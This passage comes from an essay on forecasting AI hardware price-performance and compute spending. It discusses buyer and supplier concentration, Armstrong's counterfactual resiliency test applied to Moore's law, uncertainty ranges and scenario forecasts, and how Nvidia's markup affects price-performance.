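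These companies do not make their decisions independently, because they compete with one another and some depend on the same AI developers as customers. Cloud partners own virtually all of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If a developer of that size lost its investors, several cloud companies might cut their orders in the same quarter.

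Having four buyers instead of one does little to smooth total spending. If the four are equal in size and their spending has a correlation of 0.5, the variance formula for averages gives a total that is 79 per cent as volatile as one buyer's budget. With the same correlation, a thousand buyers would only reduce this to 71 per cent.

Concentration among suppliers also makes forecasting harder. According to Epoch AI, buyers spent roughly $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, and about 80 per cent of that went to Nvidia. Nvidia's markup therefore has a large effect on the average price-performance of AI computing. Most of its rivals use the same foundry and memory suppliers.

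Even a change to a single product can noticeably affect the total AI computing power sold. Shipments of Google's TPUs by its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. That is equal to more than a third of all the AI computing power sold in the last quarter of 2025. The number of chips rose by about 65 per cent, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful ones.

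Electronic computing also had few buyers in its earliest decades, and price-performance still improved enormously. A concentrated market makes improvement in AI computing less predictable, but it does not mean that improvement will be slow on average.

### Would the trend have survived a different history?

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to judge trends that have no known cause, which he called counterfactual resiliency. A forecaster imagines a plausible change in history and asks how it would affect the data behind the forecast and the real outcome. If it is easy to change one without the other, the forecast probably rests on a coincidence.

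Armstrong applied this to a prediction by the economist Robin Hanson, who had compared the accelerations of growth that followed human brains, hunting, farming and industry. Hanson predicted another acceleration about three centuries after the Industrial Revolution, probably caused by AI or by computer emulations of human brains. Armstrong pointed out that farming could have started earlier if more animals had been easy to domesticate. An earlier start would have changed Hanson's prediction, but it has no obvious bearing on when engineers could build AI or emulations. And if brains had been easier to preserve and slice, emulations might have come decades sooner even if the history of farming and industry had been the same. Armstrong found similar weaknesses in Kurzweil's broader theory, which treats biological evolution and technology as one accelerating process.

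Moore's law held up better. Armstrong imagined histories in which silicon was rare, Intel went bankrupt early, nobody discovered photolithography, or demand was weaker. None of these changes clearly broke the trend. He concluded that Moore's law was resilient, but described his method as informal and subjective.

Commenters raised several objections:

- One asked how anybody could judge whether an imagined history was plausible without a causal model, which the test is supposed to do without.
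- Another thought the comparison mostly reflected sample size, because Moore's law had about 25 doublings behind it and Hanson had four transitions. Armstrong replied that Hanson's and Kurzweil's models included the data for Moore's law.
- A third found the accuracy unsurprising, since the industry used Moore's law as a plan. Others answered that a plan could not explain why this pace was achievable when a doubling every month was not.
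- A fourth accused Armstrong of going easy on Moore's law, which an asteroid strike in 1985 would certainly have ended. He answered that such a disaster would ruin almost any forecast, whereas Kurzweil's theory claimed to hold through a history full of asteroid strikes. He conceded that a worldwide communist takeover might have stopped Moore's law, so the claim might need the condition "in a market economy".

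The first objection is the most serious. Armstrong admitted that some small change might have derailed Moore's law, but nobody knew which one. So a trend can pass his test because people don't understand it well enough to imagine how it might fail. As they learn more about its causes, they will find more ways it could fail. For example, chip makers would have struggled to pay for each new generation of chips if none of the new markets that Tuomi described had appeared.

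AI hardware would probably do worse on this test than Moore's law did in 2012. Without computer games, there might have been no mass market for graphics processors, and AI researchers would have had no cheap parallel hardware when they began to need it, although ordinary processors could have developed just as they did. If Intel had gone bankrupt early on, other chip makers could have carried on, but if TSMC failed today, no other company could replace most of its leading-edge output for years.

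### Forecasting with ranges and scenarios

Epoch AI's interval covers only the uncertainty in the fitted slope, so a forecast needs a wider range. The next table shows 90 per cent ranges around the 49 per cent trend, calculated with the random-walk error formula. The calculation assumes that the forecaster has three years of data and that permanent yearly shocks are as large as those to transistor costs (0.24 in logarithms).

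| Years ahead | Expected gain | Range from the slope interval alone | Range with permanent shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5-fold | factor of 1.1 | factor of 1.6 |
| 2 | 2.2-fold | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 7.3-fold | 1.6–1.7 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 54-fold | 2.5–2.9 | 13 |

Extending Epoch AI's interval of 36 to 66 per cent a year over five years gives a gain of between about 5-fold and 13-fold. Allowing for shocks that accumulate widens the range to between 1.7-fold and 31-fold. A longer record would narrow this range considerably, but only if the older data still apply to current hardware.

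A forecaster also has to decide how the inputs move together. Suppose that yearly shocks to spending have a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural logarithms and those to price-performance 0.24. If they are independent, the typical error in next year's training compute is a factor of 1.7. A correlation of 0.5 raises it to 1.9, and a correlation of −0.5 lowers it to 1.5. The sign of the correlation depends on what causes the shocks. If investors panic, budgets shrink but chips get cheaper, so computing power falls by less. If an earthquake closes factories in Taiwan, prices rise and buyers may be unable to spend their budgets. A simulation that draws each input separately will miss both cases, so it is better to draw the event first and then work out its effect on every input.

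Separate scenarios help when forecasters are unsure which kind of future will happen. Epoch AI used them to forecast how many notable AI models will have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by 2027. Its conservative scenario gives about 10 models and its aggressive one about 80. Each scenario also has an 80 per cent range that covers uncertainty about hardware price-performance and the length of training runs.

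It is most useful to split a price-performance forecast into technology and markup. Nvidia's markup is currently about 4. The table shows the five-year gain in performance per dollar under fast and slow improvement in production technology, with the markup falling to 2, staying at 4 or rising to 6.

| Markup after five years | Technology improves 40% a year | Technology improves 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
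| 2 | 10.8-fold | 5.0-fold |
| 4 | 5.4-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 6 | 3.6-fold | 1.7-fold |

Over five years, fast technical progress with an unchanged markup improves price-performance by nearly the same amount as slow progress with a halved markup. The two cases are hard to distinguish from prices alone, but if the markup then stays constant, price-performance improves another 5.4-fold over the next five years in the first case and only 2.5-fold in the second. To find out which case they are in, forecasters need to track chip makers' margins and production costs as well as their prices.
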